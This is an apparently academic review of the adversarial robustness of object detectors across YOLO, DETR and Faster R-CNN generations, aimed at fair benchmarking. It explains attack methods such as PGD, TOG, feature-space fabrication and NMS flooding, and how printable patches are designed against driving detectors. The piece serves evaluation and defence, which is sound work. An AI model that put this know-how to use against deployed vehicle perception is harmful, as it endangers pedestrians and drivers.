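# Robustness of object detectors to adversarial perturbations across model generations and datasets

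## How object detectors work, how they have changed, and what a perturbation does to them

An object detector finds the objects in an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "car" or "traffic light" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance and self-driving systems run detectors on their camera images many times a second. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, and a small, carefully computed change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make these networks err. Researchers have studied this weakness for over a decade. An affected detector may miss a pedestrian, report a car where the road is empty, or mislabel a stop sign. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and computing and applying one is called an adversarial attack.

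Whether newer detectors withstand such attacks better than older ones matters to anyone choosing a detector for a vehicle. Measuring this requires some knowledge of the steps a detector takes to turn pixels into boxes, because an attack can act on any of them.

### From image to boxes

One frame from a forward-facing camera shows a wet street, a silver car ahead, a woman at the kerb and a red traffic light over the junction. Software first scales the frame to the size the network expects, commonly 640 by 640 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so at that size the network receives 1,228,800 numbers.

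The first and largest part of the network is the backbone, which is usually pre-trained on image classification. It turns the pixels into features, which are arranged in grids of cells. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe one part of the image. A typical recent detector from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, the most common family where speed matters, uses three grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, with the finer grids used to detect smaller objects. The final part of the network, the head, predicts one candidate box per cell, for a total of 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates.

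*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes this layout for one of the two heads of YOLO26, the newest model from the company Ultralytics. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score per class. COCO, the collection of everyday photographs on which most researchers train and test detectors, has 80 classes, so each candidate has 84 numbers, and the 8,400 candidates for a single frame have about 700,000 in total.

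Almost all of those candidates cover road, sky and wall, and score close to zero. A confidence threshold, say 0.25, removes every candidate whose best class score falls below it. A dozen boxes may still surround the silver car, with scores of 0.92, 0.88, 0.61 and so on, because neighbouring cells all respond to it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. The final output for the frame is one car, one person and one traffic light.

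A small change in the pixels can do harm at several of these points. If the traffic light had a score of 0.31 and the change lowers it to 0.22, the light drops off the list. A reflection on the wet road that rises from 0.19 to 0.27 joins it. The car is harder to remove. Should an attacker push down only the 0.92 box, the 0.88 box, which NMS would have deleted, survives and takes its place, so the attacker has to push down the whole cluster. (Some newer detectors put out a single box per object and have no cluster to clear. Whether that changes their robustness takes experiments to find out.)

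### How to score a detector

An evaluator decides whether a detected box is correct by comparing it with a box that a person drew. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the person's box around the silver car is 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 square pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. If the evaluator requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the detected box is correct. If the evaluator requires at least 0.75, the box is a false detection and the car counts as missed.

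Precision is the share of the returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold finds more objects but also returns more incorrect boxes. Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single threshold because it covers the whole list of boxes, ranked by confidence. The example below uses a test set with four real cars and five returned boxes.

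| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 |
| 0.30 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve. With four cars in the image, each car the detector finds adds ¼ times the precision at that point. The detector never found the fourth car, so that car adds nothing, and AP is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0.75 ≈ 0.69. Benchmarks smooth the curve in slightly different ways. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes.

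The term mAP can refer to two different measures. The older convention fixes the IoU threshold at 0.5, and people write the result as AP50 or mAP50. The COCO convention also averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards boxes that fit tightly. The same model can score very differently on the two. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) reported in *YOLOv3* that their model scored 57.9 on COCO at the 0.5 threshold and 33.0 on the average. They doubted that the stricter measure was worth having, and cited an earlier finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

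Their other complaint is relevant to attacks. In mAP, they wrote, "all that matters is per-class rank ordering". The last box in the table is wrong, but deleting it would leave the AP at 0.69 because it ranks below every correct box. A perturbation that added a hundred more false cars at a confidence of 0.30 would not change the AP either, but at a working threshold of 0.25 the detector would pass all of them to the rest of the driving system. If a perturbation lowered the first car's confidence from 0.95 to 0.20, the AP would fall only to 0.57 because the box would still be on the list. At the 0.25 threshold, however, the detector would no longer report that car.

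### What training minimizes

A detector learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows with the size of its errors. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write the loss as a weighted sum of three parts. For one candidate box, with a hat over each value that the detector predicts, they are:

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{c} s_c \log \hat{s}_c$$

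$$L_{obj} = -p \log \hat{p} - (1-p)\log(1-\hat{p})$$

$$L_{loc} = \sum_{k \in \{x,\,y,\,h,\,w\}} (b_k-\hat{b}_k)^2$$

The classification loss compares the predicted class scores with the true label *s*, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The objectness loss compares a separate score, for whether the box holds any object, with *p*, which is 1 for an object and 0 for background. When the box does hold an object, this loss is about 0.1 if the predicted objectness is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The localization loss adds up the squared errors in the box's position (*x* and *y*), height *h* and width *w*. The exact functions vary between detectors. Many use a localization loss based on IoU instead of squared errors, and several recent detectors have no objectness loss.

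Before computing the losses, the training code matches candidates to objects. In Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a candidate counts as an object if its starting box has an IoU above 0.7 with a true box, or the highest IoU of any candidate with that box. It counts as background if its IoU is below 0.3 with every true box. Candidates in between are ignored, and the localization loss applies only to those that count as objects. In YOLOv3, Redmon and Farhadi assigned exactly one candidate to each object. The other candidates contribute only to the objectness loss, except those that overlap an object well without being the best match, which are ignored. YOLOv3 therefore relies on the objectness score to keep thousands of background boxes out of its detections.

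Ren and colleagues measured how much detection accuracy depends on that score. They fed a fixed classification stage the 100 regions with the highest objectness and got 55.1% mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, an older test set with 20 classes. With 100 regions picked at random from the same pool, mAP fell to 44.6%. With 1,000 regions, the difference was small (56.3% for the highest-scoring regions and 55.8% for random ones). The experiment did not involve an attack, but it shows that scrambling the objectness scores could reduce accuracy considerably when the detector passes on a short list of regions, and very little when it passes on a long one.

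### The generations

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the features and evaluates nine anchor boxes (rectangles of preset sizes and shapes) at each position. A 1000 by 600 pixel image has about 20,000 anchors. The network gives each anchor an objectness score and a correction to its position and size, and NMS at an IoU of 0.7 reduces these to about 2,000 proposals. The second stage classifies the few hundred highest-scoring proposals (300 in most of the tests) and refines their boxes.

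YOLOv3 predicts boxes, objectness and classes in one pass, without a separate proposal stage. For each of the three anchors in a grid cell, it outputs four numbers for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. One of the box numbers, *t*, sets the width, which is the anchor's width times *e* to the power *t*, so an anchor 116 pixels wide with *t* = 0.2 gives a box 142 pixels wide. At an input size of 608 by 608, the three grids yield 22,743 candidate boxes.

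*YOLO Evolution* (Jegham, Koh and colleagues, 2024) traces the family from there to YOLOv12. Jocher and colleagues continue the history to YOLO26 and also cover detectors that use transformers. These networks rely on attention, an operation that recomputes each feature as a weighted mix of features from elsewhere in the image. The table summarizes the main steps. Its last three columns matter most to someone writing an attack, because they show which outputs exist.

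| Detector | What it changed | Anchor boxes | Objectness score | NMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | A network proposes regions; a second stage classifies and refines them | yes | yes, in the first stage | yes |
| YOLOv3 (2018) | One pass, with predictions at three scales and a 53-layer backbone | yes | yes | yes |
| YOLOv4 (2020) | New modules that pool and merge features across scales | yes | yes | yes |
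| YOLOv5 (2020) | A move to the PyTorch programming framework, with refined training recipes | yes | yes | yes |
| YOLOX (2021) | No anchors; separate branches for class and box; a dynamic rule for assigning candidates to objects | no | yes | yes |
| YOLOv8 (2023) | An anchor-free head with no objectness branch; each side of the box comes from a distribution over distances | no | no | yes |
| YOLOv10 (2024) | A second head that learns to return one box per object | no | no | no |
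| YOLO11 (2024) | More efficient building blocks and a spatial attention module | no | no | yes |
| YOLOv12 (2025) | A network built around attention | no | no | yes |
| YOLO26 (2026) | One box per object by default; plain box regression; new training losses and optimizer | no | no | optional |
| DETR (2020) | A transformer that predicts a fixed-size set of objects | no | no | no |
| Deformable DETR (2020) | Attention to a few sampled points only, for faster training; stepwise refinement of boxes | no | no | no |
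| DINO (2022) | Better starting points for the predictions, and practice on deliberately corrupted boxes | learned, not preset | no | no |
| RT-DETR (2023) | A cheaper encoder, for real-time use | no | no | no |

*YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) traces YOLOX's anchor-free design and separate branches to an earlier detector, FCOS. In an anchor-free design, each cell predicts a box directly instead of correcting a preset rectangle. Together with the new assignment rule, these changes brought the YOLOv3 architecture to 47.3% AP on COCO, which *YOLOX* (2021) reports as a gain of 3.0 points over the best earlier practice. The best earlier version therefore stood at about 44.3%, eleven points above what Redmon and Farhadi had reported in 2018. So two models called YOLOv3 can be very different.

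YOLOv8 dropped the objectness score and treats a box as background when all of its class scores are low. An attack that lowers objectness must therefore be rewritten to target the class scores. YOLOv8 also predicts each side of the box differently, assigning probabilities to (typically) 16 distances and using them to compute a weighted average, so each box requires 64 numbers instead of four. Jocher and colleagues removed this method in YOLO26, partly because it limits how far a side can lie from the cell's centre, which cuts off very large objects in high-resolution images.

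DETR reached the single box per object by another road. It starts from a fixed number of learned vectors, the object queries, each of which ends up as one prediction. During training an algorithm finds the cheapest one-to-one matching between predictions and real objects, and every prediction without a partner has to learn the answer "no object". Duplicates thus cost the network something during training, and NMS has no work left to do. Deformable DETR, DINO and RT-DETR keep that principle. (DINO the detector has nothing to do with the image-feature model of the same name.)

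YOLOv10 brought the idea to convolutional detectors by training two heads at once on the same backbone. One head may match many candidates to an object, which gives plenty of signal to learn from. The other may match only one, and at run time the detector uses that one alone. Jocher and colleagues kept the two heads in YOLO26 but changed their weights in the loss over the course of training:

$$L = \alpha \, L_{many} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{one}$$

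Here α starts high and falls linearly, shifting the emphasis to the head that the detector will use. An attacker has to choose which of the two losses to raise. Raising the loss of the many-box head while the vehicle runs the other head affects the result only indirectly, through their shared backbone.

YOLO26 also changes how small objects are used in training. The usual assignment rule considers only cells whose centre lies inside the true box. The box around a distant sign a few pixels across may contain no cell centre, and then the sign contributes nothing to what the detector learns about boxes and classes. YOLO26 enlarges such boxes when choosing candidate cells and keeps the true size for everything else.

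A higher YOLO version number does not guarantee higher accuracy, even on clean images. In *YOLOv12*, Tian, Ye and Doermann (2025) report 40.5% mAP for their smallest model, 2.0 points above the smallest YOLOv10 and 1.1 above the smallest YOLO11. Jegham and colleagues fine-tuned the same generations on traffic signs, African wildlife and ships, and found YOLOv12's results underwhelming for its added complexity. These findings can both be right because they come from different test images.

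A version name may also cover two designs. When a user asks the Ultralytics package for YOLOv3 or YOLOv5, it now loads updated files, YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u, according to its list of supported models. Ultralytics notes that the updated YOLOv5 has the newer anchor-free head. Jegham and colleagues trained the original and the Ultralytics versions on the same traffic signs with the same settings. The Ultralytics YOLOv3 reached a mAP50 of 0.766 and the original 0.562; for the smallest YOLOv5, the figures were 0.756 and 0.429. For YOLOv9, a 2024 version that mainly changed how training signals flow through the network, the original scored higher, at 0.881 against 0.845. A robustness table with a row for "YOLOv5" is hard to interpret unless it includes the exact file name.

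YOLO26 has a similar ambiguity inside a single file. Its accuracy on COCO runs from 40.9 to 57.5 mAP across the five model sizes with NMS and from 40.1 to 56.9 without, by the figures of Ultralytics. The difference is small, but the two settings use different heads. Jocher and colleagues mention that some of the software that runs exported models cannot handle the one-box head and falls back to the other automatically. A laboratory could test one head and a car could run the other. (YOLO26 came out in January 2026 and is the latest release in the Ultralytics line; the company has announced a YOLO27 but not yet released it.)

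### What a perturbation does

Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker does the reverse: the weights stay as they are, and the pixels change to raise it. With *x* for the image, *y* for the true boxes and labels, Θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \Theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel value } i$$

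The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. With ε = 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Changes of this size are hardly visible in the street frame. δ can also be limited in other ways, such as by its total size over the image, but budgets under different kinds of limits are not comparable.

A small perturbation can have a large effect mainly because an image contains so many pixel values. Suppose that changing one value by one unit, in the direction that raises the loss, raises it by a millionth on average. Changing all 1,228,800 values by 8 units, each in its own worse direction, would then raise the loss by almost 10, several times the loss for an object that the detector has confidently missed. Random noise of the same strength raises the loss far less, because its increases and decreases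 mostly cancel. The real loss does not keep rising linearly, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the directions after each one. They compute these directions from the raw candidates, before NMS, because deleting boxes by rank provides no useful gradient. The evaluator then counts the boxes that remain after NMS.

Raising the loss in this way is an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong output. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false answer in advance, substitutes it for *y* and minimizes the loss. Nguyen and colleagues sort the possible errors by outcome. Objects can vanish or new ones can appear, which an attacker may cause by lowering or raising the objectness of the candidates. An object can also keep its box but change its label. Some attacks target speed in detectors that use NMS, creating so many boxes that this step takes too long. In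 the street frame, missing one of six parked cars may not matter, but detecting a red light as green may cause a crash. In a scenario-targeted attack, the attacker chooses the false output for its effect in a driving situation of this kind.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the loss and its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. Computing them requires the weights of the detector under test. An attack that uses these weights is called a full-access attack, or a white-box attack in most of the literature. It shows roughly how badly the detector can fail, but only if the attack is strong, because a weak attack makes any detector look robust.

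Car manufacturers rarely publish the weights of their detectors. An attacker without the weights can send images to the detector and observe its output, or can compute δ on a different detector and use it against this one. The second method is called a transfer attack. The detector used to compute δ is the source model, and the detector being attacked is the target model. The attack succeeds to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. To make success more likely, attackers may use several source models and minimize a weighted sum of their attack losses, so that δ does not depend on the peculiarities of any one model. A failed transfer attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack with full access to the target, because the target may simply differ from the source.

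To apply a perturbation spread over the whole frame, an attacker must alter the image after the camera has taken it. A patch does not require this, because an attacker can print it and stick it on a sign or the back of a van. It changes only a small area, but the pixels there may take any value, so the patch is limited by its size and position rather than by ε. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels covers 2.4% of a 640 by 640 image and is plainly visible. Nguyen and colleagues describe how attackers design patches for printing by averaging the loss over many random changes of lighting and viewing angle, and by penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce and fine noise that a camera would blur.

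Published attack results are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues found that papers differ in the detectors they test, the images they use (a whole dataset, part of one or private images), the measure of success, the classes they attack (all or a chosen few), and the limits on the attacker. Suppose one test finds that YOLOv8 loses 30 points of mAP under attack and another finds that YOLO26 loses 20. The newer design may be more robust, but the gap could also arise because the attacker raised the loss of the wrong head, the source model resembled YOLOv8 more closely, or the second set of images had more large cars close to the camera. Interpreting such a gap requires separating the effects of the attack, the model and the data.

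## Choosing the attack: untargeted and targeted methods

An attacker needs a loss that describes the error they want the detector to make and a rule for changing the pixels. The common rules come from work on image classifiers, but detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers, so researchers have had to write new losses for them. Anyone comparing detectors has to choose both the loss and the rule correctly.

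### One large step or many small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2015, changes the image once. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves each value by the full budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; \Theta)\big)$$

The gradient's sign is +1 where a higher pixel value would raise the loss and −1 where a lower one would. The attack uses only this sign, so a value with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other change within the budget could raise it further.

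Since the real loss curves, projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard test in 2018, takes steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(x_t, y; \Theta)\big)\Big)$$

The clip returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. A second clip keeps values between 0 and 255.

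If a pixel in the street frame has a value of 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, its allowed range is 112 to 128. If the gradient's sign stays positive, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would raise it to 130, but the clip returns it to 128, where it stays while the sign is positive. If the sign instead turns negative after the third step, because changes elsewhere in the image have altered how this pixel affects the loss, the value falls from 126 to 124 and continues down. FGSM would have moved it straight to 128, using the gradient measured at 120.

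The number of steps also matters. A value that first falls to 112 and then rises to 128 needs twelve steps of 2 in total, so an attack that stops after ten steps cannot bring it to 128.

FGSM and PGD can give very different results. In *NumbOD*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran both against Faster R-CNN on COCO with ε = 8. The detector's mAP50 was 51.0 on clean images, 17.8 under FGSM and 4.0 under PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the detector's robustness, since its mAP50 was more than four times as high under FGSM as under PGD.

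### A loss for each goal

TOG, short for targeted adversarial objectness gradient, is a family of attacks that use the PGD update with different losses. In *TOG*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) set the budget to 0.031 and the step to 0.008 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 and 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, as in the worked pixel example. The attack starts from the clean image and stops after ten steps, or sooner if it reaches its goal.

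Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, give one loss for each of four goals:

| Goal | Loss | What the attacker does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: any wrong output | The whole training loss, for the correct objects | raises it |
| Vanishing: no objects found | The objectness loss, as if the image were empty | lowers it |
| Fabrication: false objects | The objectness loss, as if the image were empty | raises it |
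| Mislabelling: a chosen false class | The whole training loss, for the correct boxes with false labels | lowers it |

Vanishing attacks lower the same loss that fabrication attacks raise. The loss treats the image as empty, so the target objectness of every candidate box is 0, and a candidate with objectness *p* adds −log(1 − *p*). A candidate on the traffic light with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.3. If a vanishing attack lowers its objectness to 0.2, it adds only 0.22. A candidate on blank sky with an objectness of 0.02 adds almost nothing. If a fabrication attack raises its objectness to 0.6, it adds 0.92 and may well pass the confidence threshold.

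For mislabelling, the attacker copies the list of objects, swaps the labels and adjusts the image to fit the new list. The boxes in the list are still correct, so the localization and objectness loss terms keep them in place while the class changes. Chow and colleagues tried two choices of false class, the wrong class with the highest score, which for a car might be "truck", and the class with the lowest score. In their example, the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella, though a real attacker would more likely choose a label for its effect on the driving.

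Some attackers also push away from the truth. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the targeted goal as a difference of two losses, one for the true answer *y* and one for the chosen answer *y*′:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \big( L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \Theta) - L(x+\delta,\, y';\, \Theta) \big)$$

The names of the TOG variants changed between the two TOG papers. For vanishing, *TOG* lowers the whole training loss with an empty list of objects. This is equivalent to using objectness alone, because the box and class terms are sums over real objects. Fabrication, however, differs between the papers. In *TOG*, it raises the whole training loss for the objects that the detector found, which *Understanding Object Detection* calls the untargeted attack. A result for "TOG-fabrication" is therefore ambiguous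 unless one knows which of the two losses the experimenter used.

Both papers used detectors from before 2020. The untargeted and mislabelling losses carry over to a newer detector in principle, since every detector has a training loss. For YOLOv8 and its successors, the other two can use the class scores in place of objectness, treating every score ŝ of every candidate *i* as if it should be zero:

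$$L_{empty} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{c} \log(1-\hat{s}_{i,c})$$

Lowering this sum makes the detector miss objects, and raising it produces false detections. For DETR, the attacker can instead raise or lower each query's "no object" score.

### Whether vanishing counts as targeted

The literature does not agree on what counts as a targeted attack. Nguyen and colleagues call a vanishing attack targeted, with background or non-detection as the target. Chow and colleagues apply the term to vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks. Winter and colleagues reserve it for attacks in which the attacker chooses the class. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, classify attacks that leave an object with no label as untargeted.

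Researchers can disagree about whether the same attack is targeted. DAG (dense adversary generation), from 2017, was one of the first attacks on detectors. It gives each region proposed by a two-stage detector a wrong label and pushes the region's class scores towards that label. Chow and colleagues call DAG untargeted because the wrong labels are random, while Zhang and colleagues call it the first targeted attack because each region gets a specific label.

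The most workable rule is to call an attack targeted if the attacker chose the kind of error beforehand, such as making the detector report nothing (vanishing), report objects that are not there, or give a car a certain false label. An attack is untargeted if any error would do, as when DAG uses random wrong labels. Many papers use other rules, so a table of results should name each attack's goal. An average over "targeted attacks" that mixes vanishing with mislabelling is hard to use.

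### Changing the features instead of the boxes

TOG computes its gradient from the detector's final outputs, so the perturbation fits that detector's head. Heads differ a good deal between generations, more than backbones do, and several detectors often share a backbone. Backbone features are therefore an attractive target when the weights of the detector under attack are unknown.

Object-aware significant feature distortion (OSFD) is an untargeted attack. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding et al., 2024) starts from the finding that feature attacks designed for classifiers work poorly on detectors. OSFD weakens the features that correspond to an object and strengthens those around its boundary. According to Ding and colleagues, this makes other detectors more likely to confuse the object with its background. The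 method also varies the image while computing the perturbation. The attacker needs the weights of one source model and cannot choose which error will follow. Some objects may disappear or change class, and the detector may report objects that aren't there.

Zhang and colleagues used features for a much more specific goal. Earlier targeted attacks changed the label of an object that the detector had already found, so they had nothing to work with on an empty road. Their attack makes the detector report an object of a chosen class in any image. The attacker first picks a guide image that contains such an object, say a person, and runs the detector on it to record the features. The attacker then alters the victim image until its features resemble those of the guide. The loss is

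$$L = \frac{1}{H \times W}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big|\,w_i\,(v_i^{adv}-v_i^{guide})\,\big|^2$$

where *v* stands for the features in channel *i*, *F* for the number of channels, and *H* and *W* for the height and width of the feature grid. The weight *w* matters because the guide image also contains a background that the attacker does not want to copy. It is the product of two parts. One is large for channels that raise the score of the chosen class, which the attacker finds from the gradient of that score. The other is large for cells where the guide image has strong features, since these usually lie on an object. The update is that of PGD, with ε = 16, a step of 1 and 80 steps.

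No earlier attack had the same goal, so for comparison Zhang and colleagues modified TOG and CAA (a method that uses scene context) to raise the objectness and the chosen class score together. They attacked 1,000 images from COCO with eight chosen classes each, and 1,000 from BDD100K, a driving dataset, with six each. The table shows the average share of attempts in which the detector reported the chosen object.

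| Detector and images | Modified TOG | Modified CAA | Feature-space attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 17.2% | 21.6% | 42.1% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.2% | 26.9% | 99.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 60.9% | 69.4% | 90.5% |
| YOLOv5, BDD100K | 0.2% | 24.4% | 98.3% |

The feature-space attack is the strongest in every row, but the margins may be unreliable. TOG's 0.2% on YOLOv5 seems to reflect an attack that failed to run properly more than a robust detector. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the objectness and class scores, which come from the same layer in YOLOv5, pulled the pixels in conflicting directions.

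Another of their results suggests that 80 steps were too few for the older methods. They also computed universal perturbations, in which the same δ is applied to all 1,000 images. That δ could also be used to attack any one of those images, so a thorough single-image attack should succeed at least as often. But against Faster R-CNN on COCO, the universal versions of modified TOG (23.9% against 17.2%) and CAA (29.0% against 21.6%) did better than the single-image versions. The single-image attacks had evidently not found the best perturbations, so the table probably understates what TOG and CAA can do.

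Removing the weighting lowered the success rate of the feature-space attack on Faster R-CNN from 42.1% to 26.3%. The perturbation budget had a larger effect. At ε = 8, the usual setting for TOG, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of attempts on Faster R-CNN and 96.1% on YOLOv5. All of these attacks used the weights of the detector under test.

### Several source models and the rest of the scene

When an attacker uses several source models at once, their losses can favor opposite changes to the same pixel. Suppose that raising one pixel value by one unit changes the loss by +0.9 on Faster R-CNN and by −0.2 on YOLOv3. With equal weights, the sum is positive, so the attack raises the pixel value even though this lowers the loss on YOLOv3. With weights of 0.15 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOv3, the sum is slightly negative, so the attack lowers the pixel value.

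EBAD, the method of *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023), first adjusts these weights to balance the source models against each other, without using the target. It then tunes the weights to the particular target. The attacker sends the perturbed image to the target, reads the loss, changes the weights and computes a new perturbation, repeating until the target gives the chosen wrong label. The same procedure can attack segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. EBAD takes extra memory and time, and it depends on having a varied set of source models.

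Winter and colleagues point out that EBAD uses the target's loss value, and they place it between full access and no access, although the paper's title calls the attacks black-box. An attacker outside the car would not normally have this value. In their own benchmark, Winter and colleagues used one of the source models as the target and then tested the finished images on other detectors.

CAA (context-aware attack) also computes a perturbation on several source models to get a chosen wrong label. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, added information on which objects tend to appear together, and at what relative sizes and positions. Boats rarely appear among parked cars, and a detector that has learned this from its training images may be less likely to label one of the cars a boat. Changing the other labels in the scene to objects that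 often appear with boats can make the false label more likely. Winter and colleagues found that, as a side effect, CAA made detectors report objects that were not there, more often than EBAD did.

EBAD and CAA both suit mislabelling. Neither was built to hide an object or to flood the detector with false ones.

### Flooding non-maximum suppression

According to Winter and colleagues, the fabrication attack Daedalus gets around NMS by shrinking the boxes. For example, two candidates for the silver car might each be 60 by 60 pixels, with centres 8 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 0.76, so NMS at a threshold of 0.5 removes the weaker one. If a perturbation shrinks both to 8 by 8 pixels, they no longer overlap and both survive. Repeating this across the whole grid fills the output with small false boxes.

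PhantomSponges aims at speed. It adds objects that do not exist while trying to leave the real detections alone, so that the system slows down without an obvious loss of accuracy. Its loss rewards a large number of boxes that pass the confidence threshold and a low overlap between them. NMS in its plain form compares each box it keeps with all that remain. A dozen boxes that do not overlap need 66 comparisons. If all 8,400 candidates of a typical recent YOLO model passed the threshold and none overlapped, NMS would need about 35 million. (Many implementations set a maximum number of boxes, which limits the delay.)

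The attacker computes one universal perturbation on a set of training images with a YOLO model and adds it to every later frame. Its budget limits the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel, so its ε of 70 is not comparable to TOG's ε of 8.

These two methods can do little to slow detectors that do not use NMS, such as DETR, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 with its default head. An evaluator can still add a PhantomSponges perturbation made on YOLOv3 to images for DETR, but this would measure whether the false objects transfer to DETR, not whether DETR can be slowed down.

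### Cost, access and the detectors each method can attack

The table lists each method's purpose and what an attacker needs to compute it. The times come from different computers and image sizes, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Goal | What the attacker needs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | Any of the four | Weights of one model | 0.4 to 1.7 seconds |
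| Feature-space fabrication | A false object of a chosen class | Weights of one model, and a guide image | Not reported; 80 steps |
| OSFD | Untargeted | Weights of one source model | 44 seconds |
| EBAD | Mislabelling | Weights of several source models, and the target's loss value | 17 seconds |
| CAA | Mislabelling | Weights of several source models | 84 seconds |
| Daedalus | Fabrication | Weights of one model that uses NMS | Not reported |
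| PhantomSponges | Fabrication and delay | Weights of a YOLO model, and training images | Almost none once computed |

The figures for OSFD, EBAD and CAA come from Winter and colleagues. Those for TOG come from Chow and colleagues and include detection time. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, CAA would take nearly five days, OSFD two and a half days, and TOG a couple of hours at most. Repeating the test on ten detectors would probably mean using fewer images for the slow methods or buying more computers.

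Time also limits what an attacker could do to a moving car. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. Chow and colleagues' vanishing attack on a small YOLOv3 model took 370 milliseconds per image. Their universal version took eight hours to compute and then 1.4 milliseconds to apply, though it reduced accuracy less. Computing it required the detector's weights, so it belongs with the full-access attacks in a comparison, although they call it a black-box attack because applying it requires no access to the detector.

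Some older methods cannot run on single-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD, which have no proposal network. DAG relabels the proposed regions. RAP (robust adversarial perturbation) lowers their objectness and shifts their boxes. UEA (unified and efficient adversary) trains a second network to produce perturbations and uses the proposals to decide which features to distort. Chow and colleagues could therefore compare these three with TOG only on Faster R-CNN, where UEA took 0.17 seconds in total, TOG 1.7, RAP 4.0 and DAG 8.0. UEA was the fastest, but its changes were more visible, reaching about 87 on the scale of 0 to 255.

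Zhou and colleagues write that FGSM and PGD cannot be directly applied to single-stage detectors, and that TOG cannot attack newer designs such as Sparse R-CNN, a two-stage detector without a standard proposal network. In their results for VFNet, a single-stage detector, the entries for FGSM, PGD, DAG and RAP are blank. The claim about FGSM and PGD can only be true of particular implementations, because TOG is PGD with a detector's loss, and Chow and colleagues ran it on YOLOv3 and SSD, which are both single-stage detectors. An attacker who can compute the gradient of Sparse R-CNN's training loss can use the same update on that detector, although the published code may well need rewriting first.

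NumbOD, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, uses only a detector's final boxes and class scores. It selects the predictions that best match the real objects, shifts their boxes towards the top left corner of the image, and raises the background score while lowering the true class's score. It also concentrates the perturbation in edges and fine texture. Zhou and colleagues tested it on nine detectors, including YOLOv5 and Deformable DETR, with full access to each.

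An attack can also depend too much on one way of preparing the images. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) presented AFOG, an attack designed with transformers in mind that learns where in the image to concentrate the perturbation. Winter and colleagues considered AFOG for their benchmark but left it out. It cut DETR's mAP to 13.2% when the images stayed at the size used during the attack, but DETR reached 66.6% when they scaled the same images back to their original size.

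The safest basis for a comparison across generations is therefore a PGD attack with full access, using each detector's own loss and the same goal, budget and number of steps for all of them. The number of steps should be high enough that doubling it changes the results little. More specialised methods can be added where they fit. A missing result for DAG on YOLOv8 or a harmless one for PhantomSponges on DETR reflects the method's limits and is not evidence that the detector is robust.

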